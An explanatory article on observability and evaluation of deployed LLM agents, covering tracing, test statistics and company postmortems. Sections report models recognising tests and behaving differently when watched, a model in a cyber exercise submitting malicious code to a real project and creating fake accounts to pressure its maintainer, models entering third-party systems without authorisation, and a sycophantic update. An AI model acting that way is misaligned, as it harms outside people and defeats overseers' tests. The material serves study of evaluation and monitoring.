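# Observability for deployed LLM agents: tracing, OpenTelemetry conventions and evaluation in production

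## What observability means for an agent in use

An LLM agent is a large language model together with the software that lets it call tools and act over several steps. Observability is the ability to work out what such an agent did and why from data recorded while it served real users. The engineer Rudolf Kálmán introduced the term in control theory, where a system is observable if its internal state can be inferred from its outputs alone. Software engineers borrowed the idea for large internet services and now apply it to agents, which can do the wrong thing even when every part of the software works.

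### The agent loop

A language model on its own only turns text into text. The software around it, called the harness, lets it act. The harness sends the model the user's request, the operator's standing instructions (the prompt) and a list of tools, each with a name and the arguments it takes. The model replies either with text for the user or with a request to call a tool with certain arguments. If the reply is a tool request, the harness makes the call, adds the result to the text so far and sends everything back to the model for another reply. The cycle ends when the model gives a final answer or the harness reaches a limit. A run is the whole process, from the user's request to the final answer or action.

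InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026) describes OpenAI's coding agent in these terms and treats the loop as common to all agents. The loop can be simple. For test runs, Anthropic recommends a while-loop that alternates model calls with tool calls.

A developer writes an ordinary program's sequence of operations in advance, but an agent chooses its steps as it runs. Each choice depends on text that earlier choices produced, so a mistake in one step can lead to mistakes in later ones. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives this as a reason agents are harder to test than single answers.

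### Logs, metrics and traces

Telemetry is the data that running software emits about itself. The *Observability primer* from OpenTelemetry, the project behind the main open standard for this data, distinguishes three kinds. A log is a timestamped message from one component, such as a note that the payment service started at 10:21. A metric is a number aggregated over a period, such as the share of refund calls that failed in the last five minutes. A trace follows a single request through all the programs that handle it and records a tree of timed steps, called spans. The trace for one customer's message might include spans for a model call, an order lookup and a refund.

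Tracing took its present shape at Google. *Dapper, a Large-Scale Distributed Systems Tracing Infrastructure* (Sigelman, Barroso and colleagues, 2010) explains that one web search could involve thousands of machines and many services, each run by a different team, so an engineer who saw a slow response often could not tell which service was at fault. Dapper attached an identifier to a request, passed it from program to program and joined the timed steps into a tree. It ran continuously, because odd behaviour is hard to reproduce, and recorded only a fraction of requests to limit overhead. In the following years, each vendor of monitoring tools maintained its own formats and libraries, and customers who changed vendor had to strip out the old code, according to OpenTelemetry's own history. Two attempts at a common standard, OpenTracing and OpenCensus, merged in May 2019 to form OpenTelemetry.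 The Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), which hosts open-source infrastructure projects, accepted it that year and moved it to the incubation stage in 2021, according to Virtualization Review's *OpenTelemetry Pushes Deeper into Cloud Observability* (2026). It reached graduation, the last stage, on 21 May 2026. CNCF's *Cloud Native Computing Foundation Announces OpenTelemetry's Graduation* (2026) reports more than 12,000 contributors from over 2,800 companies. Although the general standard is mature, its conventions for agents are still emerging.

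### A refund that went wrong

An online shop might use an agent to handle refunds by chat. A customer has two recent orders, one for a lamp and one for a kettle. She writes that the lamp arrived broken and asks for her money back. The agent calls a lookup tool, which returns both orders, and then calls the refund tool with the kettle's order number. The payment service pays out and returns a success code, and the agent tells the customer that her refund is on its way. Every call succeeded and the exchange took no longer than usual, but the shop refunded the wrong order.

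The shop is invented, but researchers have described similar failures. *Agent System Operations* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how to keep agents running reliably, gives the example of a medical scheduling agent whose patient wants to keep an appointment until a new slot is confirmed. The agent cancels the appointment first and then finds no new slot. In another example, an expenses agent classes a sightseeing tour as a conference activity and reimburses it. All the tool calls in the first case can return success codes, and all the spans in the second complete normally.

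Monitoring, in the narrow sense, means watching for failures that someone has identified in advance, usually by setting a threshold on a metric. The shop's alarms for error rate and response time would not have gone off. An engineer could write a rule that the refunded order must match the customer's complaint, but only after thinking of this failure, and checking the rule would require interpreting her message. Software had this problem before agents. OpenTelemetry's primer gives the example of a shop site that is up 100% of the time but is unreliable because it does not always put the black shoes in the cart when the user clicks on them.

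Offline evaluation scores an agent on prepared tasks outside live use. Anthropic gives a sample test for a refund agent. Its automatic checks require the agent to verify the customer's identity, refund no more than 100 and send a confirmation. The ticket must also end as resolved and the refund as processed, within a conversation of at most ten turns. A model also grades the agent's empathy, the clarity of its explanation and its use of the refund policy. If the kettle cost less than 100 and the agent followed the usual procedure, the wrong refund could pass every automatic check. Anthropic offers the test only to illustrate types of check, and one more line naming the correct order would catch the error. But the test's author would first have to think of giving the imaginary customer two orders.

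With online evaluation, the shop would score real runs during or after live use. A reviewer, or a second language model acting as a judge, could see that the customer complained about a lamp but the agent refunded a kettle. Of these methods, this is the most likely to catch the error before the customer does. It works only if the shop has kept the text and selects that run for scoring, and the reviewer or model notices the mismatch.

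An audit checks whether a system and its operator meet stated rules. It is often done at intervals, and often by outsiders. An auditor who compares a quarter's refunds with the complaints behind them might find the error, but months late.

Observability becomes useful when the customer writes back, though it would not have caught anything by itself. If the shop has kept good records, an engineer can tell whether the lookup returned both orders and the model picked the wrong one, or whether it returned only the kettle. The first problem requires changing the agent, and the second requires repairing the order database. Without the records, the engineer can only try the request again, and the agent may well get it right this time. OpenTelemetry's primer uses the term "unknown unknowns" for questions like this, which nobody knew to ask when they built the system. In TWIML AI's *How to Find the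 Agent Failures Your Evals Miss with Scott Clark* (2026), Clark, who heads the observability vendor Distributional, similarly divides the work into telemetry at the base, then monitoring for known signals, then analysis of live data for unforeseen problems.

In practice, troubleshooting and evaluation use the same telemetry. OpenTelemetry's *AI Agent Observability* notes that engineers ordinarily use telemetry for troubleshooting, but that they also feed it into evaluation tools when working with agents, which can behave differently on the same input.

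### What the shop would need to record

Dapper stored the names of the calls between programs but none of the data inside them, because that data could be private. This is usually enough to find a slow service, but not to find what went wrong with the refund. The lookup and the refund happened in the expected order at the expected speed, and the only visible fault is a wrong order number. An agent's records therefore have to cover more than a service's.

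They need the order of the steps, since the scheduling agent's only mistake was cancelling before it had confirmed. They also need the inputs to each decision: the customer's words, the prompt and the result of the lookup. Wang and colleagues make the same point about agent traces, noting that each step's inputs and outputs arise during the run and vary between runs, whereas calls between ordinary services follow fixed formats.

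Versions matter because the agent's parts change separately. The shop may edit its prompt on Tuesday, the model's supplier may release an update on Wednesday, and another team may rename a field in the order tool on Thursday. An engineer who reruns Monday's request on Friday is then testing a different agent.

The effects of a run need their own record, because the agent's account of them isn't enough to establish what happened. Anthropic distinguishes the transcript, which is the full record of a test, from the outcome, which is the final state of the environment. If an agent writes that it has booked a flight, that claim is part of the transcript, while the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. At the shop, the agent's message that a refund is on its way is true, but only the payment record shows which order the refund was for.

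An experiment by Wang and colleagues suggests that even the final state is not enough to judge an agent's run. They built 32 simulated tasks, including a refund with two order records, and ran each three times. In 72 of the 96 runs, they deliberately altered one of the agent's decisions, for instance by making it select the wrong order. Each update to an order left a permanent audit entry, so the agent could later correct the order but could not erase the record of having changed the wrong one.

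| Setting | Final result correct | No unsafe operation | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 25.0% | 50.0% | 25.0% |
| Repair after the run had failed | 99.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Interruption during the run as well | 97.9% | 87.5% | 85.4% |

Repair after the event corrected nearly all the final states but did not make the runs safer. Only a detector that read the record during the run and stopped the agent improved safety. It found all 72 faults without a false alarm, but the researchers had planted those faults in a controlled setting, and naturally occurring mistakes may be much harder to detect. The experiment also doesn't measure what the recording itself contributed, since every setting had the same record. The experiment's lesson for the shop is that a check on the order number does the most good before the refund call, when it can still stop the payment.

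Wang and colleagues would go further and record the model's internal signals, such as attention maps (which parts of the text the model weighted at each step) and the scores it gave to possible next words. A company that uses a model through a provider's API will rarely have access to much of this.

The last requirement is a judgement of whether the agent's action was correct. A success code means only that the payment service accepted a valid instruction, as it did with the kettle refund. A person or program has to compare the action with what the customer wanted and record the result, because timing data can't show whether they match.

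### The state of practice

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked practitioners how far organisations do any of this, and published the answers in March 2026 as NIST AI 800-4, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026). The report uses "monitoring" to mean any measurement of a system after it enters working use, including online evaluation, and divides it into six categories.

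| Category | Question | Applied to the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system continue to work as intended? | Does the money go to the order the customer meant? |
| Operational | Does the system maintain consistent service across its infrastructure? | Do the model, the order database and the payment service respond on time? |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent to humans and high quality? | Can the customer tell from the reply which order the shop refunded? |
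| Security | Is the system secure against attacks and misuse? | Can a message trick the agent into paying out? |
| Compliance | Does the system adhere to relevant regulations and directives? | Does the agent keep to consumer law? |
| Large-scale impacts | Does the system promote human flourishing? | What happens to customers at large when agents settle most disputes? |

The wrong refund is a failure of functionality, and the shop's operational monitoring would have reported a normal day.

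Rao and colleagues drafted a first version of the categories from 23 papers, then discussed it with practitioners at three workshops in April and May 2025. One was for federal agencies (33 attendees), one for outside experts (26) and one for members of a NIST consortium (157). These figures add up to 216, but Rao and colleagues also give a total of over 250. Two reviewers then sorted the participants' statements by theme, and the reading list grew to 87 papers. Nobody recorded the workshops, so the quotations come from notes. The results are good evidence of what people in the field find difficult, but they don't show how many companies monitor their agents, or how well, and they predate the past year's growth in agent use.

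Their main finding is that best practices, validated methods and even a common vocabulary are still "nascent", although everyone they consulted agreed on the need. One participant said, "It's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how." Participants also had not settled how monitoring differs from an audit.

Two of the more specific complaints apply directly to the refund. The first is that logs are scattered across distributed infrastructure, so the model call, the lookup and the payment may be recorded in separate systems with nothing to link them. This is largely an engineering problem, which tracing is designed to solve. The second is the lack of ground truth, a trusted record of what the right answer would have been. Rao and colleagues quote research in which such labels, for systems in live use, are "often delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable". The shop gets its label only when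 the customer complains about the lamp again, and she may never do so.

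## Why tests before release cannot settle how an agent will behave

When the shop tests its agent before release, it has the ground truth that live use lacks. Its engineers invent the customer, decide which order she means and check whether the agent refunds that one. They can repeat the test as often as they like, and a mistake costs nothing. The argument that such tests still can't settle how the agent will behave rests on five premises:

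1. A test set is finite, so it can miss rare failures.
2. Real requests differ from test requests.
3. The model, the prompt, the tools and the data change after the tests.
4. Users adapt to the agent.
5. A model may behave differently when it recognises a test.

Each of these reasons alone leaves some doubt about how an agent will behave, but they are not equally well supported. The limits of a finite test set follow from arithmetic, while the claim about agents recognising tests rests on experiments that are still hard to interpret. Tests before release are still useful because they find common failures that a shop would otherwise learn about from its customers.

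### What a clean result proves

Suppose the agent fails on a share p of requests and each run is independent. The chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%, which is approximately 3/n. For 1,000 runs, solving (1 − p)^1000 = 0.05 gives p ≈ 0.003, or 0.3%. If the true rate were higher, 1,000 runs without a failure would happen less than 5% of the time.

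At a very large shop with 200,000 runs a day, a failure rate of up to 0.3% means up to 600 failures a day, though the true number may be far lower. But an agent that fails once in 10,000 runs would pass all 1,000 tests about 90% of the time and still cause 20 failures a day.

| Test runs, all without failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day at that bound | Chance that an agent failing 1 in 10,000 passes |
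|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 5,900 | 99% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 600 | 90% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 60 | 37% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 20 | 5% |
| 600,000 | 0.0005% | 1 | almost none |

The calculation assumes that the test requests are a random sample of those the shop will later receive, that the runs are independent, and that the checks detect every failure. If the shop runs 100 tasks ten times each, and failures depend mainly on the task, it has effectively tested only 100 cases and the bound is nearer 3%. If its checks detect half of all wrong refunds, the bound doubles.

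The shop can overcome much of this by paying for more tests. An automated test can run thirty thousand simulated conversations, and a wrong refund costs the shop one kettle, so it may reasonably accept the remaining risk. The limited number of tests is a more serious problem where a single failure does great harm, or where a person has to grade every run.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

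Test scores can also hide inconsistency. Two similar-looking measures bring it out. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k tries at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. If c of n recorded tries were correct, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n, then:

- pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)
- pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

A model that is right on five of six tries has a single-try score of 83%. If four of those six tries are picked at random, at least one is always right, so pass@4 is 100%. All four are right only 33% of the time, which is the model's pass^4. Pass@k suits a mathematician who needs one good proof and can discard the failed attempts. A shop needs pass^k because it can't discard the refunds its agent gets wrong.

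Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured both on 18 recent models in *Humanity's First Exam*, using the pass^k metric from a 2024 benchmark for tool-using agents. Their exam has 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions are grouped into 136 families, each with an original and three close variants. Each model tried every question six times. The strictest score, family pass^4, is the chance of getting all four questions in a family right on four tries each, which requires 16 correct answers in a row.

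| Model | Single try | At least one of 16 tries correct | All 16 tries correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 100% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 100% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 99.3% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 98.8% | 18.6% |

The best five models scored 96% to 98% on a single try and averaged 85.8% on the strictest score. If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors had fallen at random, it would have succeeded on all 16 tries only about 70% of the time. It did better because its errors clustered on a few questions. Across the models, roughly half of the shortfall came from questions that a model failed on every try, and the rest from questions that it failed only sometimes. A single try will reveal a question that a model always gets wrong, but will usually miss one that it gets wrong one time in six.

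These figures don't estimate how often models fail on everyday requests, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had already failed. Misread images account for 73% of the wrong answers, and such errors would be rare for a refund agent that handles text. The exam uses single questions without tools, so it doesn't show how errors add up over an agent's run. If an agent made 20 independent decisions and got each right 99% of the time, it would finish without a mistake in 82% of runs, though a real agent can sometimes notice an error and correct it.

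### Forecasting failures too rare to see

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to get more information out of a small test. An ordinary test records only whether each reply was bad, but a request that drew a good reply might still draw a bad one on another try. They call the chance of a bad reply the request's elicitation probability. Even if a thousand requests all draw good replies, these probabilities show which requests were most likely to draw a bad one, and how likely.

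The method has four steps:

1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each test request, either by sampling many replies or by computing the chance of one particular bad reply from the model's word probabilities.
2. Convert each p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, log(1/n) = aψ + b, where 1/n is the share of requests that score at least ψ. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, gives reasons to expect a nearly straight line at the far end of many distributions.
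4. Extend the line. A test of 1,000 requests reaches only as far as the worst one in 1,000, but the line gives an estimate for the worst one in 100,000.

Most of the experiments used requests for instructions to make dangerous substances. When Jones and colleagues forecast from 900 requests to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts for the worst request came within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72% across all test sizes. That margin is wide, since a request forecast to fail 5% of the time might really fail anywhere from 0.5% to 50% of the time. The forecasts usually erred on the safe side, understating the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores.

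They also forecast the chance that at least one request fails, which is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). This can be high even when no single request is likely to fail. If 10,000 requests each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing, the chance of at least one failure is 63%.

The method can go wrong if the test set includes one unusually bad request, which moves a line fitted through ten points, or if the test is too small to reach the region where the line is straight. The experiments covered single replies and multiple-choice answers, with deployments at most a thousand times the size of the test. For an agent, the shop would have to run each request many times, because it can't easily compute the chance that a whole sequence of tool calls goes wrong. Running each of 1,000 requests 100 times would take 100,000 runs. Above all, Jones and colleagues assumed that test and live requests come from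 the same distribution, and they left adaptive attackers, new uses and changes over time to later work.

### Requests that nobody thought of

Running more tests won't show how the agent handles customers with several orders if every test customer has only one. Suppose that 2% of the shop's real customers have two similar recent orders, and that the agent refunds the wrong one in 5% of those cases. That is one wrong refund in every 1,000 runs, or 200 a day at 200,000 runs a day. A million tests without such a customer would reveal none of these errors.

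A model can fail one request even when it succeeds on very similar ones. Kelly and colleagues tested models on families of four similar questions. Among the 12 best models, between 61% and 85% of the families with any failure had just one failing question, and the model got the other three right on all six tries. In one spatial reasoning family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question, although a manual check had found that all four followed the same logic. Success on similar requests is therefore weaker evidence than one would expect that a model will handle a new one.

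In *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents*, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026) use a game to imitate conditions that tidy tests leave out. The agent has to collect keys and reach an exit on a grid, but it sees only the nearby squares, some of what it sees is wrong, and hazards spread as it moves. The best of five models won half its games on the smallest grid and 38% on the largest. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka also conclude that the ranking of models changes with the conditions, but each grid size had only 50 games, and on two of the three sizes the leader was ahead by a single game. The results show that these conditions are hard for agents, but they don't measure how much worse a shop's agent would perform under them.

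A shop whose human staff have answered refund chats for years can test the agent on what real customers wrote instead of inventing requests. This removes much of the problem, but people may write differently to a machine, and a recorded conversation stops being usable once the agent asks something the clerk didn't. Jones and colleagues similarly concede that trial releases to a few users can correct for unrealistic requests, but not for changes over time.

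### Changes after the test

A test result applies only to the version the shop tested, and a supplier can replace the model without the shop doing anything. Kelly and colleagues used Gemini 3.5 Flash while writing their questions but left it out of the results, because before the final scoring Google had retired it and was sending requests for it to Gemini 3.6 Flash. A shop with the old name in its code could have kept using that name without noticing the switch, unless it recorded which model answered.

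The shop can fix the model's version for as long as the supplier offers it, keep a history of its prompts and rerun the tests after every change to the agent, but it can't stop its order data from changing. If a sale doubles the number of customers with two recent orders, the agent's failure rate can rise even though nobody has changed the agent.

Little of the evidence here measures how much such changes matter. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka's game changes the agent's own abilities every 100 steps, for example by making its movement less reliable. But the four stronger models' winning games averaged between 23 and 85 steps, so most of those games probably ended before the first change.

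### Users who learn

People who write tests before release haven't yet seen how customers use the agent. Once it is in use, some customers may find that saying an item "arrived broken" gets a refund faster than saying they "changed my mind", and tell others. Honest customers may start to send two-word messages because the agent looks up the other details.

Testers can play such users before release through red-teaming. They attack the system, often using another model to write the attacks, and adjust to what works. Jones and colleagues used their forecasts to choose between a cheap attacking model and an expensive one on a fixed budget. The forecasts picked the better attacker in 63% of 223 settings, against 54% for always making the more common choice, and in 79% of the settings where the true results differed by more than a hundredfold. Jones and colleagues warn that red-teaming can find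 failures too rare for any user to meet, and can miss others by testing the wrong kind of request.

Customers may also adapt in ways that help the shop. Those who learn to quote an order number will prevent the kettle refund. Adaptation is therefore a reason to expect the live failure rate to change, but it doesn't show whether the rate will rise or fall.

### Models that recognise a test

"Evaluation awareness" is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. Researchers measure it in several ways, which support different conclusions.

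Some studies test only whether a model can distinguish tests from real use. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) examined Llama-3.3-70B with linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. The probes could separate test prompts from real ones, and they classified existing safety tests as tests. In one study by the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models, all the models could reliably distinguish AISI's scenarios from deployment data when prompted to do so. Neither result shows that a model uses this ability.

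Other studies count how often a model mentions, unasked, that it might be being tested. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025), a talk by the head of the testing organisation Apollo Research, reports a rise from 1–2% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 20.6% for some experimental models. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation (a test of whether it acts as intended) in 96% of cases. The tests differ too much to treat these figures as a single trend, but recognition of tests has clearly become common.

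A model may recognise a test without acting differently. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a LessWrong post, cheema (2026) uses the term "evaluation invariance" for a model that acts the same whether or not it believes it is being tested. By Anthropic's measure, awareness of being tested shaped a substantive choice by Mythos 5.2 in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema notes that Anthropic says little about how those choices changed, or by how much. Hobbhahn offers more direct evidence from experiments in which researchers altered the awareness itself. Covert harmful behaviour became more common when they removed it and less common when they added it, so in those experiments a test that the model recognised would have made it look safer than it was.

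Whether a model can recognise a test matters less for the refund. Picking the wrong order is a slip, and there is little reason to think a model would avoid it only when it detects signs of a test, though it might check its work more carefully. Models still get a puzzle about steaming mugs wrong, even though it looks very much like a test. Recognition is a larger worry for conduct that a model could predict testers would penalise, such as telling the customer that a failed refund had gone through.

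### A test that reached real people

An AISI test in July 2026 shows that the line between testing and deployment can be unclear. The institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network as a cybersecurity exercise. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), AISI had deliberately left internet access on, as was its standard practice then, and the model's usual cyber safeguards were off. In 9 of the 43 runs, the model went beyond the scope of the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. AISI (2026) found that no real-world harm resulted.

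The model described the people it was targeting as simulated. To test how much this belief mattered, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the case with simulated tools and no internet access. They added up to 16 pieces of information to the model's summary of its earlier work, suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. As the evidence grew, Mythos 5 more often said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person, but it continued the attack in every sample, even with all 16 additions. When they also explicitly told it not to attack, it still continued in 3 of 25 samples. Five of the six other models compared also often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would cause harm.

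A test that only asked these models for their judgement would therefore have misrepresented their behaviour. The case also complicates Hobbhahn's finding, because here the belief in a simulation accompanied worse conduct. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect motivated reasoning, in which the model adopts the conclusion that lets it finish the task. They add that some models label even real use a simulation, and so advise evaluators to treat bad conduct in a test as important evidence even when the model labels the situation unreal.

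Newer Claude models attacked less. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or recognition of the test explains the drop. Järviniemi and colleagues think recognition may explain part of the improvement in Opus 5.5. They left GPT-6 Astra out of the replays because it recognised the simulation too often. The rate of 9 runs in 43 also can't be applied to ordinary use, because the exercise called for hacking and the safeguards were off.

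Tests can also reach real systems by accident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which a misconfiguration connected Claude models to the open internet although they had been told they had no access. The models got into real third-party systems without authorisation. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts and the fourth among transcripts that this search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as severe. Anthropic could run these searches only because it had kept records of its tests, much as a company would keep records of an agent's live use.

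### How much better tests and staged release would solve

The shop could close much of the gap by testing on real requests, repeating each test many times, rerunning the tests after every change, and then releasing the agent in stages, first to a small share of customers and with a way to withdraw it. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) recommends a version of this for agents that run computer networks, with independent checks that become stricter as the agent gains more power to act. Apollo Research, which is seeking the role of outside tester itself, proposes in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that outside testers work inside AI companies throughout development, because testing the finished model is too late to catch problems during internal use.

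For the shop, this is a strong answer to the problem of finite tests. One percent of its traffic is 2,000 runs a day, so fifteen days without a failure would lower the upper bound on the failure rate to about 1 in 10,000. An agent that failed at that rate would make about one mistake every five days during the trial, instead of 20 a day at full traffic. If the shop picks the customers at random, the trial also almost completely solves the problem of unrealistic requests. It largely addresses the concern that a model might recognise a test, since the runs are real, although the model may still suspect one.

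Staged release is weaker on the other two premises. The shop can stage its own changes, but not a change in its customers' orders or an unannounced change by a supplier. Fifteen days with 1% of customers also gives people little time to find ways to trick the agent and share them. The approach also has the least evidence where the shop needs it most. Bilal and colleagues found comparatively strong evidence for agents that look things up and diagnose faults, but much less for agents that make changes themselves, as a refund agent does.

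Staged release also depends on observing live runs, because two thousand real refunds a day lower the bound only if the shop can tell which ones went to the wrong order.

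## Cases and studies comparing test results with results in use

Before its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, OpenAI scored the new version offline, had experienced staff talk to it and tried it on a small number of real users. The results were good, but the company was withdrawing the update four days after the full release began. This case and the ones that follow come from the companies' own accounts, which are detailed and often unflattering but cover only problems that a company noticed and chose to publish.

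### An update that users liked in the trial

The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the cause probably lay in reinforcement learning. In this stage of training, the model writes replies, reward signals rate them, and training makes highly rated replies more likely. OpenAI had added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. It believes that this and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

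No evaluation in OpenAI's release process measured sycophancy, although its researchers were already studying related problems. The offline evaluations generally looked good, as did the A/B test, in which a small group of users tried the new version and OpenAI compared their thumbs ratings, preferences and usage. Only some of the expert testers had doubts, reporting that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI gave the test results more weight than these impressions and released the new version, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

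The A/B test used real users' requests, so it avoided the artificiality of an offline test. It failed because it measured approval, and the model's fault was seeking approval too eagerly. OpenAI had also just trained the model partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so the model was likely to do well in a trial that counted them. The shop would make the same mistake if it judged a trial of its refund agent by customer ratings alone, since customers will like an agent that grants every refund.

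The release began on a Thursday and reached all users the next day. Staff watched early usage and user feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday the problem was clear. They changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the old version on Monday. The scale of the service probably helped them spot the problem quickly. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports 500 million weekly ChatGPT users, so even if very few of them complained, the company would have received many complaints within two days.

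### Faults that affected a small share of requests

Anthropic took much longer to find a set of faults in the summer of 2025. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three overlapping bugs in the systems that run its Claude models:

- A routing error sent some short requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for very long texts. It affected 0.8% of that model's requests at first. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across servers raised the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour two days later.
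- A faulty setting occasionally gave a high probability to words that didn't belong, so an English question could draw a reply with Thai characters in it.
- A bug in a compiler, the program that translates code for a particular chip, sometimes dropped the most probable next word. A workaround from December 2024 had been hiding this bug, and engineers removed the workaround because they thought they had fixed the underlying cause.

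Users began to complain in early August, but at first Anthropic could not distinguish their reports from the usual variation in feedback. It opened an investigation in late August, after the complaints became more frequent and persistent. Engineers did not immediately connect a jump in complaints on 29 August with the traffic change made that day. The three bugs produced different symptoms on different platforms, and the same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Privacy rules that limit engineers' access to conversations slowed the search further.

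Anthropic's usual checks had included benchmarks, safety evaluations and initial releases to small groups. It says the evaluations missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The routing error was also too rare to noticeably change an average score. Even if all the misrouted requests, 0.8% of the total, had failed, the overall success rate would have fallen by less than one percentage point, which is within the noise of a 1,000-question test.

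The fault also affected users unevenly, which the average did not show. About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. If a user's first request was misrouted, later ones were likely to go to the same server. To find a fault like this, engineers have to compare quality between servers or between users. Anthropic has since developed more sensitive evaluations and said it would run them continuously on its production systems, where they can catch routing errors. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a notice on its status page, gives 17 September as the date of resolution, six weeks after the first bug appeared.

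### Three changes to a coding agent

In spring 2026, users of the agent Claude Code complained that it had become less capable. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes the complaints to three changes in the software around the model. Anthropic's API, through which other companies use the same models, was unaffected.

The first change lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium, because the model sometimes reasoned for so long that the screen appeared frozen. Anthropic's tests had found that medium effort gave slightly lower intelligence and much shorter delays on most tasks. In this case the tests had detected the decline that users noticed, but Anthropic had underestimated how much they would mind it. The company first tried to make the setting more visible, but most people kept the default, and it eventually restored high effort.

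The second change contained a bug. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation so that the model can refer to why it made each edit. To reduce users' costs, Anthropic meant to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Instead, the software deleted it at every turn for the rest of the session. The agent kept working without a record of its earlier reasoning, and users saw it repeat itself and choose odd tools. Several human and automated reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests and use by Anthropic's own staff had all failed to catch the bug. Two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce, and engineers needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

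The third was an instruction in the system prompt to write at most 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in a final reply unless the task needed more. Several weeks of testing showed no decline. During the investigation, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a wider set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop for both models tested.

A broader offline test would therefore have caught the third fault before release, and a test that left a session idle for an hour might have caught the second. Anthropic needed live users to detect them only because nobody had thought to run those tests. The second fault may also have been visible in ordinary telemetry. Deleting old reasoning meant that requests no longer matched the stored text that makes repeated calls cheaper, and Anthropic believes this explains separate complaints that usage limits were running out too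 fast. An alarm for a drop in the share of requests that matched could have drawn attention to the bug without anyone having to judge the quality of the agent's work.

### How long the faults lasted

The accounts give dates for each change and its reversal, though not always for the moment when somebody first recognised the problem.

| Change | Reached users | Repair or withdrawal | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
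| GPT-4o update | 24 April 2025 | 28 April 2025 | 4 |
| Claude: misrouted requests | 5 August 2025 | 4 September 2025 | 30 |
| Claude: stray characters | 25 August 2025 | 2 September 2025 | 8 |
| Claude: dropped words | 25–26 August 2025 | 4 September (Haiku 3.5) and 12 September (Opus 3) | 9–18 |
| Claude Code: lower effort | 4 March 2026 | 7 April 2026 | 34 |
| Claude Code: deleted reasoning | 26 March 2026 | 10 April 2026 | 15 |
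| Claude Code: word limits | 16 April 2026 | 20 April 2026 | 4 |

The date for the GPT-4o update is when the rollback began, which took about a day to complete. The date for the misrouted requests is when Anthropic deployed the fix. The fix did not reach all of Anthropic's own platforms until 16 September, and it was still being rolled out to Amazon's at the time of the postmortem.

The change in GPT-4o's manner affected all users from the start, and OpenAI reacted within days. The misrouting at first affected fewer than 1% of requests and lasted a month. The word limits lasted four days, but Anthropic was already investigating complaints when it introduced them. The reduction in effort lasted longest, partly because Anthropic had chosen it and tried other remedies first.

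In all these cases, users supplied the main signal. A shop can't rely on that, because it has far fewer users than OpenAI or Anthropic and some errors give users no reason to complain. For example, a customer who is refunded the price of a kettle instead of her broken lamp may be satisfied if the kettle cost more.

### A case that monitoring caught

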